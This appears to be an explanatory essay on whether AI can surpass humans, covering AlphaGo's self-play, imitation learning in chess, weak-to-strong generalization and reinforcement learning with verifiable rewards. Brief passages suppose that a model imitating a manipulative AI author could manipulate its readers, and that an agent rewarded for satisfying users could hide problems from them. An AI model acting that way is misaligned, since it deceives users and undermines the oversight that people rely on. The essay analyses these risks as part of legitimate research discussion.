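A very strong piece of work may also suggest that its author is not human. Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would most likely have been top grandmasters, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. As AI improves, a request for brilliant research will increasingly lead a model to predict what an AI would write. The researchers considered this the most serious problem, because the predicted AI might be trying to manipulate its readers. A model's attempt to imitate such an AI could be harmful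 even if the model isn't superintelligent. They therefore recommended asking for the work of humans in a world without advanced AI, which they hoped would yield human-level and slightly superhuman abilities. Although they favored conditioning, they didn't expect it to take models much further.

Training a model to follow instructions doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* argues that such a model predicts what a helpful answerer would say, and that a helpful answerer asked for the solution to alignment would say that nobody has found it. Reinforcement learning can avoid this when there is a way to judge success, because it favours successful attempts, regardless of who might have written them. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that by 2024 the question of what a model could do if trained only to predict human text no longer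 had practical importance, since developers were already adding other kinds of training.

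## The view that only learning from experience goes beyond humans

Some researchers agree with Cotton-Barratt that AI has little left to learn from imitation near the human level, and with Yudkowsky that AI won't stop there. They think a system gets further by learning from experience, which means acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. Their best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory.

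### How AlphaGo learned

A Go player usually has a couple of hundred legal moves to choose from. At 250 per turn, a program that looked ten moves ahead would have to check about 10²⁴ sequences. DeepMind's program AlphaGo avoided this by combining imitation, self-play (training against versions of itself) and search:

1. DeepMind trained a "policy network" on about 30 million moves from games between strong human players. Given a position, it assigned a probability to each move a person might play. This is next-token prediction with moves in place of words.
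2. A copy of that network then played against other versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely.
3. DeepMind used the self-play games to train a second network, the "value network", which estimated from a position who would win.
4. During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations. The policy network picked out the plausible moves. If it left five per turn, looking ten moves ahead would take about ten million sequences. The value network judged the positions at the end of each line, together with quick simulated games called rollouts.

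AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes Lee as widely considered the greatest player of the decade.

### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally make it closer to the edge. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, AlphaGo's policy network gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000. That network had learned from human games, so the figure estimates how likely a person was to play there.

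AlphaGo could still choose the move because of how the search divides its effort. At each step it follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers. The first is the average value of the positions it has searched after that move. The second is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. At first the bonus favours the moves a person would consider. But after about 3,000 tries, P/(1 + N) for a move with P = 0.3 has fallen to about 0.0001, the same as for an untried move with a probability of one in 10,000. From then on, the average values matter more and more.

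In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey argues that the high value of move 37 must have come from self-play, because the rollout policy had been trained on human positions. Bailey also asks whether the search could have missed the move, so luck may have played a part.

A commenter on *what was so great about move 37* recalls that the commentators first suspected the move was a misclick, then said it was known to be bad, and finally accepted it. An Younggil, a professional player, called it "rare and intriguing" but praised Lee's reply too, and thought the lead changed several times afterwards. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, however, calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

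Later computer analysis supports the move regardless of who won the game. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the Go program KataGo rated it better to make one exchange of moves first and then play the same move.

People can also find moves with an estimated probability of one in 10,000, so the figure alone doesn't show that AlphaGo's move was beyond human ability. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated probability, and it helped him win. But AlphaGo had a reason to choose its move, which a pure imitator would lack. A program that only sampled from the policy network would have played AlphaGo's move about once in 10,000 tries, without any sign that it was better than the alternatives.

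### Learning without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in October 2017, skipped the imitation step. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program started with random play, knowing only the rules, and used a single network both to suggest moves and to predict the winner.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search rates the positions that follow it highly and uses 60% of its tries on that move. Training then pushes the network's probability for the move towards 60%. It also pushes the network's prediction of the winner towards the actual result. The next round of games starts with the better network, so the search can find improvements it couldn't find before. Silver, answering questions online, said that search "massively" improved the play from which the next network learned.

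Ord thought this loop might have a counterpart in language models. Its advantage over imitation is that the examples improve as the learner does, because AlphaGo Zero's search usually played better than the network alone. The process can still stall, but there is no reason it would stall at the human level.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Colyer, 2017), a digest of DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, reports that after 19 hours the program had learned basics such as which groups of stones can survive. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days it had also overtaken AlphaGo Master, the version that beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

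Elo ratings show roughly how large these gaps are. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The last column below applies that formula to each earlier version. The rating for Master is approximate.

| Version | First learned from | Elo rating | Expected wins against AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
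| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | human games | 3,144 | 1 in about 130,000 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | human games | 3,739 | 1 in about 4,100 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | human games | 4,800 | 1 in about 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | self-play only | 5,185 | – |

In a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. This is clearly right for Go, but it is less clear that human games had been holding the earlier versions back, because AlphaGo Zero also differed from AlphaGo Lee in several other ways, including its single network and lack of rollouts. Silver and Hassabis gave most of the credit to the new training algorithm. Extra hardware during play doesn't explain the improvement, since AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of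 Google's AI chips and AlphaGo Lee on 48.

AlphaGo Master is the more useful comparison because it started from human games, as a language model starts from human text. It still ended up more than 1,000 rating points above the version that beat Lee. Human examples therefore did not cap its ability once it had learned enough from experience, and they might not cap a language model's either.

DeepMind then generalised the method. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules of each game. According to Hassabis, it mastered chess within hours and beat the best specialised programs of the time, such as Stockfish. It also found new strategies in a game that people had already studied heavily with those programs.

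### What Go provides that most tasks don't

The rules of Go work as a perfect simulator because they determine exactly what the board will look like after any move. They also determine who has won. A game takes very little computation to play, so AlphaGo Zero could play millions.

Learning to set prices for a chain of shops differs from learning Go because no program can work out exactly how customers will react to a higher price. Even the result can be disputed, since profits may rise this year because the chain is using up goodwill that it will need later. Each trial takes months and can lose real money. A learner could practise on simulated customers, but it might find a strategy that works only because the simulation is wrong. This can't happen in Go, where the simulated game is the real one.

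Self-play also gives beginners something to learn from, because when two of them play each other, one wins even if both play at random. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games never become hopeless or trivial. Most tasks have no such opponent. A novice who designs bridges by placing girders at random will produce only bridges that collapse, and will learn very little from them.

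Self-play leaves weaknesses even in Go. Researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which is normally far stronger than any person. In a game analysed in *Adversarial policies in Go*, this attacker makes poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. The attacker then sets a trap that a person would easily see, and KataGo's position collapses. Amateurs can use strategies like this to beat programs that no professional could beat in a normal game.

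A plausible explanation is that a program trained against itself encounters only the positions that its own style of play produces. If both sides have the same weakness, neither exploits it, so training never corrects it. A superhuman rating measures results against normal opponents and is weak evidence of how a system will behave in situations that its training never produced. Those situations may matter most for a system that acts in the world.

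The best human players are also closer in strength to the programs than the ratings indicate. Lantz reports in *go lives* that in 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo won two of three exhibition games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor, which is worth roughly one extra move at the start. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but that advantage was evidently enough to make the games competitive.

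### From games to the world

David Silver led the reinforcement learning work at DeepMind that produced AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found the field. In their 2025 paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that reinforcement learning could go well beyond games. They say that imitating humans, on its own, "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics and tasks.

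Like JustisMills, Silver and Sutton first point to the limited supply of human data. They say that text generated by a fixed procedure doesn't solve the problem, because an improving system soon outgrows it. They therefore want data that improves as the learner does, as AlphaGo Zero's games did.

They also argue that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond current human understanding, so existing data can't contain them. This is too strong, because in the earlier example of the drug and the hormone, a system could discover the connection without running an experiment. Their argument works better where only a new observation can decide between explanations, as with the patients who farmed bats and shared a well.

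They illustrate this with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. They say an agent that never runs such tests will become an echo chamber for what people already believe.

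Silver and Sutton's most original proposal is to reward an agent according to the measured consequences of its actions, which they call a grounded reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person typically rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. If an agent proposes a strange cake recipe that would taste wonderful, an expert who only reads the recipe may mark it down, and training will then steer the agent away from it. The agent can't get beyond what its judges can recognise. With a grounded reward, someone would bake the cake and ask the people who eat it. Other examples of grounded rewards are heart rate, exam results and the strength of a material.

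An agent of this kind would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and would act through computers, instruments and robots. It might also learn to reason in ways that don't resemble human language. One example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving mathematical statements. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning.

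AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can add to human data, but it shares Go's main advantage, since a computer can check every proof. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. They think this is now possible because agents can use computers much as people do, and because reinforcement learning has started to work on open-ended reasoning. Using computers lets agents act in the world, which removes a real obstacle, but it doesn't make the results any quicker or easier to judge.

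### What it would mean for safety

The essay acknowledges that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, and that systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. Ord and JustisMills counted human oversight and ease of interpretation among the advantages of models that learn from human text.

Silver and Sutton also expect some benefits, because an agent that learns continuously could notice that its behaviour worries people and change it. They suggest a reward with two levels. A network combines measurements such as sleep and heart rate into a score, and the user's satisfaction gradually adjusts how the network combines them. If an agent told to make paperclips began to use too many resources, signs of human concern would change its reward before the agent did serious damage.

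This works only if people notice the problem in time and can still correct it. For an agent rewarded for satisfying its users, hiding a problem may also be easier than fixing it. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

Lastly, they argue that learning from the physical world takes time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself. A drug trial can't finish overnight, however clever its designer. This limit applies to medicine and much of engineering, but it is far weaker for an agent that learns in a simulator, as AlphaGo Zero did when it went from random play to beating AlphaGo Lee in three days.

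### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left DeepMind to test his view. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, was incorporated in November 2025, and he became a director in January 2026. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest first funding round at the time, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. By September Silver had brought in six people with the title of cofounder, four of them former DeepMind colleagues. The company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

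Ineffable's plan is more radical than the essay, which only predicted that experience would come to outweigh human data. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which Huang and Lin wrote for one of the company's investors, describes a "superlearner" that will discover everything from its own experience, from basic movement to language and science. They sum up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation."

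FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a forecast from the summer of 2026, found no papers, demonstrations or benchmark scores from the company. The company's main computing cluster had started running only in June, so the lack of results is not a sign of failure. The forecast's median date for a first public result is February 2028.

The strongest objection to the plan is that nobody has yet taught a system an open-ended task without human data. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models, but these models, including those that set their own practice tasks, are first pretrained on human text. Pretraining supplies the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of randomly producing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷, so a model that had never seen human text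 would in practice always fail.

A superlearner would therefore need a series of tasks that starts with ones it can solve by accident and leads gradually to science. In Go, playing an opponent of equal strength provides this series automatically, but somebody has to build it for the rest of human knowledge. Huang and Lin say that Ineffable's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", so the quality of that world is as important as the learning algorithm.

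Sutton's recent work suggests how hard this could be. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, which also aims to build agents that learn continuously from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its understanding of the world. If they are right, an agent could become superhuman in a simulator and still have much to learn in the real world, where experience comes slowly.

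FutureSearch thinks Ineffable's first result will most likely be in games or simulated environments (33%), and puts the chance of mathematics at 18%. Success in another game would mostly repeat what AlphaZero did. A system that started with no human data and learned to do useful work outside its simulator would answer the objection.

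## Whether an imitator can outperform the people it copies

The three views disagree about how capable a system can become by copying people. Chess allows a direct test, because ratings measure the strength of both people and programs, and researchers can choose whose games a model learns from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models only on games by fairly weak players, then checked whether the models played better than any of them.

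### Training on weak players

The games were played on Lichess, a free chess site, from January to October 2023. The researchers trained separate models, each with about 50 million parameters, on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, which looks like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The researchers never gave it a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The records included the results, but nothing in training rewarded a model for winning.

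Each model then played the chess program Stockfish 100 times at each of three strengths. It lost any game in which it failed to write a legal move in five attempts. At temperature 1, no model beat its cap. At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most likely continuation, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap. A player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000, so the model capped at 1000 played much better than anyone it had learned from.

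Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues had already noticed the effect in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. The paper describes nine versions of a program that predicts human moves, each trained on players at one level between 1100 and 1900. Every version plays above the level of the players it was trained on. The paper compares the 1100 version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. That version's blitz rating on Lichess was 1487, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022).

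### Why a vote can beat every voter

Suppose a model learns equally from k players, and player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). The model with the lowest loss gives each move its average probability across the players:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Each move can be scored by the chance of winning after it. A program that samples from f̄ in effect picks a player at random for every move, so its expected score is the average of the players' expected scores. That average can't exceed the best player's expected score, so plain sampling can't beat the best player. This result, Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1, assumes that every player is equally represented in every kind of position.

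Lowering the temperature shifts the imitator from averaging the players' choices toward taking a vote among them, because more of the probability goes to the most popular move. By Proposition 2, if always playing the most popular move would beat the best player, then sampling at any low enough temperature will too.

Suppose a player with ten legal moves chooses at random 40% of the time and otherwise plays the best move. A random choice also lands on the best move one time in ten, so the player chooses the best move with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 and each of the other nine with probability 0.04. The player has only about a 1% chance of playing the best move ten times in a row. A model that has learned these probabilities and always takes the most likely move will play the best move every time. Proposition 3 covers this case, in which a model outperforms a single teacher whose mistakes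 are random.

Proposition 4 deals with players who are good at different things. Suppose one player is perfect in openings and picks randomly among ten moves in endgames, and another does the reverse. In either phase, the best move has an average probability of (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, and each alternative has 0.05, so the vote is right in both phases even though each player is reliable in only one. With 100 specialists, each perfect in a different phase and random in the rest, the best move would have a probability of 0.109 and each alternative 0.099. The vote would still be right in theory, but the model would have to learn the probabilities very precisely.

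Voting fails when people make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of players choose the same bad move and the other 40% choose the best one. The table shows how often a model would play the best move in each case, assuming openings and endgames are equally common.

| Case | Best player | Model at T = 1 | Model at T = 0.5 | Model at T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player with random slips | 64% | 64% | 97% | 100% |
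| Two specialists | 55% | 55% | 93% | 100% |
| Mistake shared by 60% of players | 100% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

### Scattered and shared mistakes

Real players make both kinds of mistake. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and used Stockfish to evaluate the moves. The model's move matched Stockfish's first choice 22.6% of the time at temperature 1 and 29.6% at 0.001. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points in an average position, and by more than five in some. The researchers concluded that most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. That fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one blunder.

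Even so, the vote missed Stockfish's first choice about seven times in ten. Many of the moves it chose instead were probably almost as good, but some were likely mistakes that weak players share. Maia provides more direct evidence of shared mistakes. Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. It could hardly do so if people blundered at random, since a typical position has about 30 legal moves.

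### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 failed because its training games were less diverse. They argue that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. To test whether the games were less diverse, they measured the normalised entropy of people's moves, which is 0 when everyone plays the same move in a position and 1 when all legal moves are equally popular. Entropy was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500.

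This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because entropy falls whenever players agree, even on bad moves. With ten legal moves, a player who moves at random 10% of the time has a normalised entropy of 0.22, and the group in which 60% share a mistake has 0.29. A vote removes every error in the first case but adds errors in the second. The researchers were able to measure entropy only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

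*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) suggests why strong players might differ from weaker players by more than making fewer mistakes. Adding search to Maia improved its predictions, and the improvement was larger for players stronger than those it had learned from. Those players may be better partly because they do planning that weaker players don't do at all, and a vote among weaker players can't supply that planning.

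A test by Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, counts against another possible explanation, that a small model that can't see the board can't play much better than 1500, whatever games it learns from. The two models with lower caps did both stop at about that level. But while the model capped at 1500 rated 1733 on Stockfish's own scale, which isn't comparable with its Lichess cap, Chess-GPT, a model of the same size that also reads games character by character, rated 1873 after learning from other games. DeepMind models that had learned from an engine's judgments rated between 2403 and 2584 without searching ahead, and the weakest of them had only 9 million parameters. Maia-3, presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), learned from human games at every level and rated 2271 when asked for the moves of a player rated 2800. Small networks can play much better than 1500, and the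 examples they copy seem to matter a great deal.

All these ratings are rough. Maia-2, an older predictor of human moves, rated 76 points below the model capped at 1500 when both played Stockfish. But against Badanin's base model, Maia-2 scored 34.7% and the capped model only 13.5%. Zhang and colleagues' ratings also come entirely from games against Stockfish. That is a reason to doubt small differences between their models, but probably not a gain of about 500 points, especially since Maia showed a similar effect on Lichess.

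### Pooling what different people know

A model can be right about something that most people get wrong if those who know the subject write more about it. In the example of the shared mistake, suppose the 40% who know better each write twice as much as the others. They produce 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, of the text, so the vote gives the right answer. Proposition 1 no longer applies, because the experts aren't equally represented on every question.

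Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, prove that a model trained on two experts can beat both this way only if the better expert on a question also tends to write more about it. They then tested the idea with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about invented people and places. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it did little better than a single expert. An answer that only 20 of 100 experts give can still be the most common one if the other 80 give many different wrong answers.

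In another test, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. The model's accuracy came close to 100% when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

The hardest questions required facts from two experts' areas, as in the earlier example of the drug and the hormone, so no expert could answer them. A model with a billion parameters got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and over 60% when it wrote out the connecting fact first. This supports Janus's claim that a model can learn connections no author has made. But both facts were already in the training text, and the model had also trained on 80,000 examples of facts joined in the same way.

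### Learning from a weaker teacher

The idea of combining unreliable answers to get good ones is much older than language models. *DC-W2S* (2026) cites Dawid and Skene's 1979 work on reconciling conflicting labels. Machine learning has long used ensembles, which combine the answers of many models and are often more accurate than any one of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single model at low temperature does something similar with the answers of the people it learned from.

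Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student that is more capable than its only teacher. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they let a small language model stand in for the people. It labelled a set of examples, and a much larger pretrained model trained on those labels, mistakes included. To find out what the larger model could do at its best, they also trained it on the correct labels. They then measured how much of the gap the student had closed:

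performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a teacher at GPT-2's level. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and close to none on chess puzzles with the weakest teachers. For the weakest teacher and strongest student on the language tasks, the researchers raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed.

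Voting doesn't explain most of this. The student had already learned a lot about the tasks in pretraining, and Burns and colleagues thought the teacher only needed to bring that knowledge out. The pretraining text included human-level work, so the experiment shows that a model can surpass one particular teacher, not that it can surpass people in general.

The student can also lose this advantage through too much training. With unlimited labels from the teacher, it should learn to copy the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. In practice, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, but many still got worse when trained for too long. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks, though finding that point requires the correct answers.

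Researchers still disagree about why students outperform their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the student has more capacity, its training discourages it more strongly from fitting every label, or training stops before it learns the teacher's errors. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students still lag behind models trained on correct labels, and confidently wrong labels can ruin training when the test examples differ from the training examples.

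### Moves that the crowd overlooks

A vote won't select a good move that almost nobody would play. Human players would have chosen AlphaGo's move 37 about once in 10,000 times, and lowering an imitator's sampling temperature makes the move even rarer. If the most popular move has a probability of 0.3 at temperature 1, it is 3,000 times as likely as move 37. At temperature 0.5, it is 9 million times as likely.

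Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not. They mention Decision Transformer as another way to go beyond the training examples. It learns from records labelled with their scores, and a user can then ask for a higher score than any in the data. This resembles Sutskever's suggestion of asking what a person of exceptional insight would do, and both work only if the model can extrapolate correctly. Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills out of their account.

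Imitation could still produce a model that outperforms the best individual. A vote among the world's top chess players would keep most of what they know and remove their occasional lapses, so it might beat each of them. The gain would depend on how many of their mistakes differ from player to player, and the result for the model capped at 1500 suggests that the gain may shrink as players improve. The gain may be larger in research, where even the best specialists know little outside their own fields and a model can combine what they have written.

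## Evidence that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model has

The argument for a ceiling depends partly on the claim that training after pretraining mostly draws out abilities a model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If the training creates new abilities, a trained model should solve problems that its base model can't solve even in hundreds of tries.

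### Giving the base model more tries

The researchers compared open models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six sets of problems, ranging from school exercises to the AIME. They also tested models that write code and a model that solves problems containing pictures. Each model and its trained counterpart got the same prompt, without worked examples. They sampled answers of up to 16,384 tokens at a temperature of 0.6 and measured pass@k up to k = 128 on some tests and k = 1,024 on others.

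The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions with free-form answers, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, one trained model led by nearly 30% at first but fell behind its base model as k increased.

The trained models also solved very few problems that their base models had not. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had failed to solve only one of those.

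### An example with two problems

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 2% of tries and problem B on 1%. After training, the model solves A on 60% of tries but B on only 0.01%. The pass@k formula gives:

| | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, A | 2% | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| Base model, B | 1% | 10% | 39% | 92% |
| **Base model, average** | 1.5% | 14% | 52% | 96% |
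| Trained model, A | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Trained model, B | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| **Trained model, average** | 30% | 50% | 50% | 51% |

The trained model is 20 times as good with one try, but the base model does better with 49 or more tries because it can still solve both problems, while the trained model has almost lost the ability to solve one of them.

### Why training can narrow a model

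RLVR reinforces only answers that the model samples. In the DeepSeek procedure, the model makes 16 attempts at each question. The base model in the example has about a 28% chance of solving A at least once in those 16 attempts. If exactly one attempt succeeds, it scores +3.87 and each of the others scores −0.26, so training strongly favours whatever that attempt did, and the next batch is more likely to contain a success.

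Suppose that algebra solves A and drawing a diagram solves B. As algebra keeps working on A and similar problems, the model becomes more likely to start with algebra on every problem, including B. Once its chance of solving B falls to 0.01%, all 16 attempts fail in more than 99.8% of batches. The attempts then get equal rewards, so nothing pushes the model back towards diagrams. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which the model commits to a wrong approach before it produces a rare correct answer. It predicts that the losses will be mainly on problems the base model solves only occasionally.

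Unlike AlphaGo Zero, RLVR has to start from a pretrained model. Yue and colleagues think this also limits RLVR, because attempts that stray far from what the model learned in pretraining are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Training therefore tends to keep the model's behavior close to that of the pretrained model.

Lost variety is only part of the explanation. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. Longer training also made the narrowing worse. Between steps 150 and 450 of one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 on new problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, compared with 69.1% for the base model.

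### Whether the reasoning was already there

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved on fewer than 5% of tries. On a set of school problems, the base model solved 25 such problems, with at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. For the AIME, they first removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning. The base model had at least one correct chain on five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model on four of six. These numbers are small, but the base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where passing every unit test by luck is very unlikely.

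The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers. They sampled 16 answers from each model to each of two AIME problems. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, about the same as the base model's own most typical answers. The researchers concluded that the base model could already have produced this reasoning.

Two problems are too few to settle the question. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can be low even when the base model would almost never take a few decisive steps. Suppose an answer is 1,000 tokens long and the base model gives ten of those tokens a probability of one in a million each. The answer's perplexity is only about 15% higher than if those ten tokens were certain, but the base model is 10⁶⁰ times less likely to write it.

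To find out whether the result depended on the training algorithm, the researchers compared six, including GRPO, which the DeepSeek procedure uses. On a test of 821 competition problems, the six trained models solved between 23.8% and 28.1% with one try per problem, while the base model solved 10.2%. But the base model solved 69.1% at least once in 256 tries, more than 40 points above every trained model's single-try score, so it still had plenty of ability that better training could draw out.

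The same comparison is weaker evidence that training shrinks what a model can do. At k = 256, the six models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three scored slightly higher than the base model. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six scored slightly higher. At this stage of training, RLVR had hardly changed the range of problems the models could solve, and the clear losses came later.

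Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base model at every k. This is consistent with the idea that a model can gain new abilities from outside examples but not from its own attempts. However, it doesn't show where R1 got its abilities, and R1 is a much larger model that was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

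Even if RLVR never takes a model past the abilities of its base model, those abilities need not stop at the human level. A base model might occasionally make a connection that no person has made, such as the one between the drug and the hormone, and RLVR could make it do so reliably. The finding supports a human ceiling only if pretraining also stops near human ability.

### One training problem, and wrong rewards

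In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Teaching a model new mathematics should take many problems, so this result suggests that RLVR draws out ability the model already has.

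Another problem that worked about as well was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model usually got every step right except the last, a cube root, and it answered 12.7 more than half the time. The answer key gave 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The model could already nearly solve this problem, so training on it alone can't have taught the model much mathematics.

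Wang and colleagues found that a large part of the gain came from learning the expected format, including when they trained on the full set. The base model had responded to one test question by repeating the word "Highlight" without giving an answer.

They also trained the model on the sail problem with an answer key of 929,725. The model never gave that answer, so it never earned a reward, but it still reached 64.4% on MATH500, apparently because another part of the training encouraged varied output. With an answer key of 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gave, it reached only 57.0%. Rewards mattered more on the harder 2024 AIME, where the model scored 6.7% before training, 9.6% after training with the answer key of 929,725, and 17.5% after training with an answer key of 12.8.

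In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a larger Qwen model with random rewards. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. In the first version of the paper, they also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers.

The researchers think random rewards can help because of a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token at 5% reaches it at 6%, but a token at 90% never reaches it, because the limit would be 108%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen habits that are already common. This model often reasoned by writing computer code, without running it, and answers that did so happened to be better. Their share rose from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

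*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the Qwen models may have seen the test problems in pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model in the random-reward experiment could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Drawing out memorized answers would still be eliciting something the base model already has, but it would be weak evidence about reasoning.

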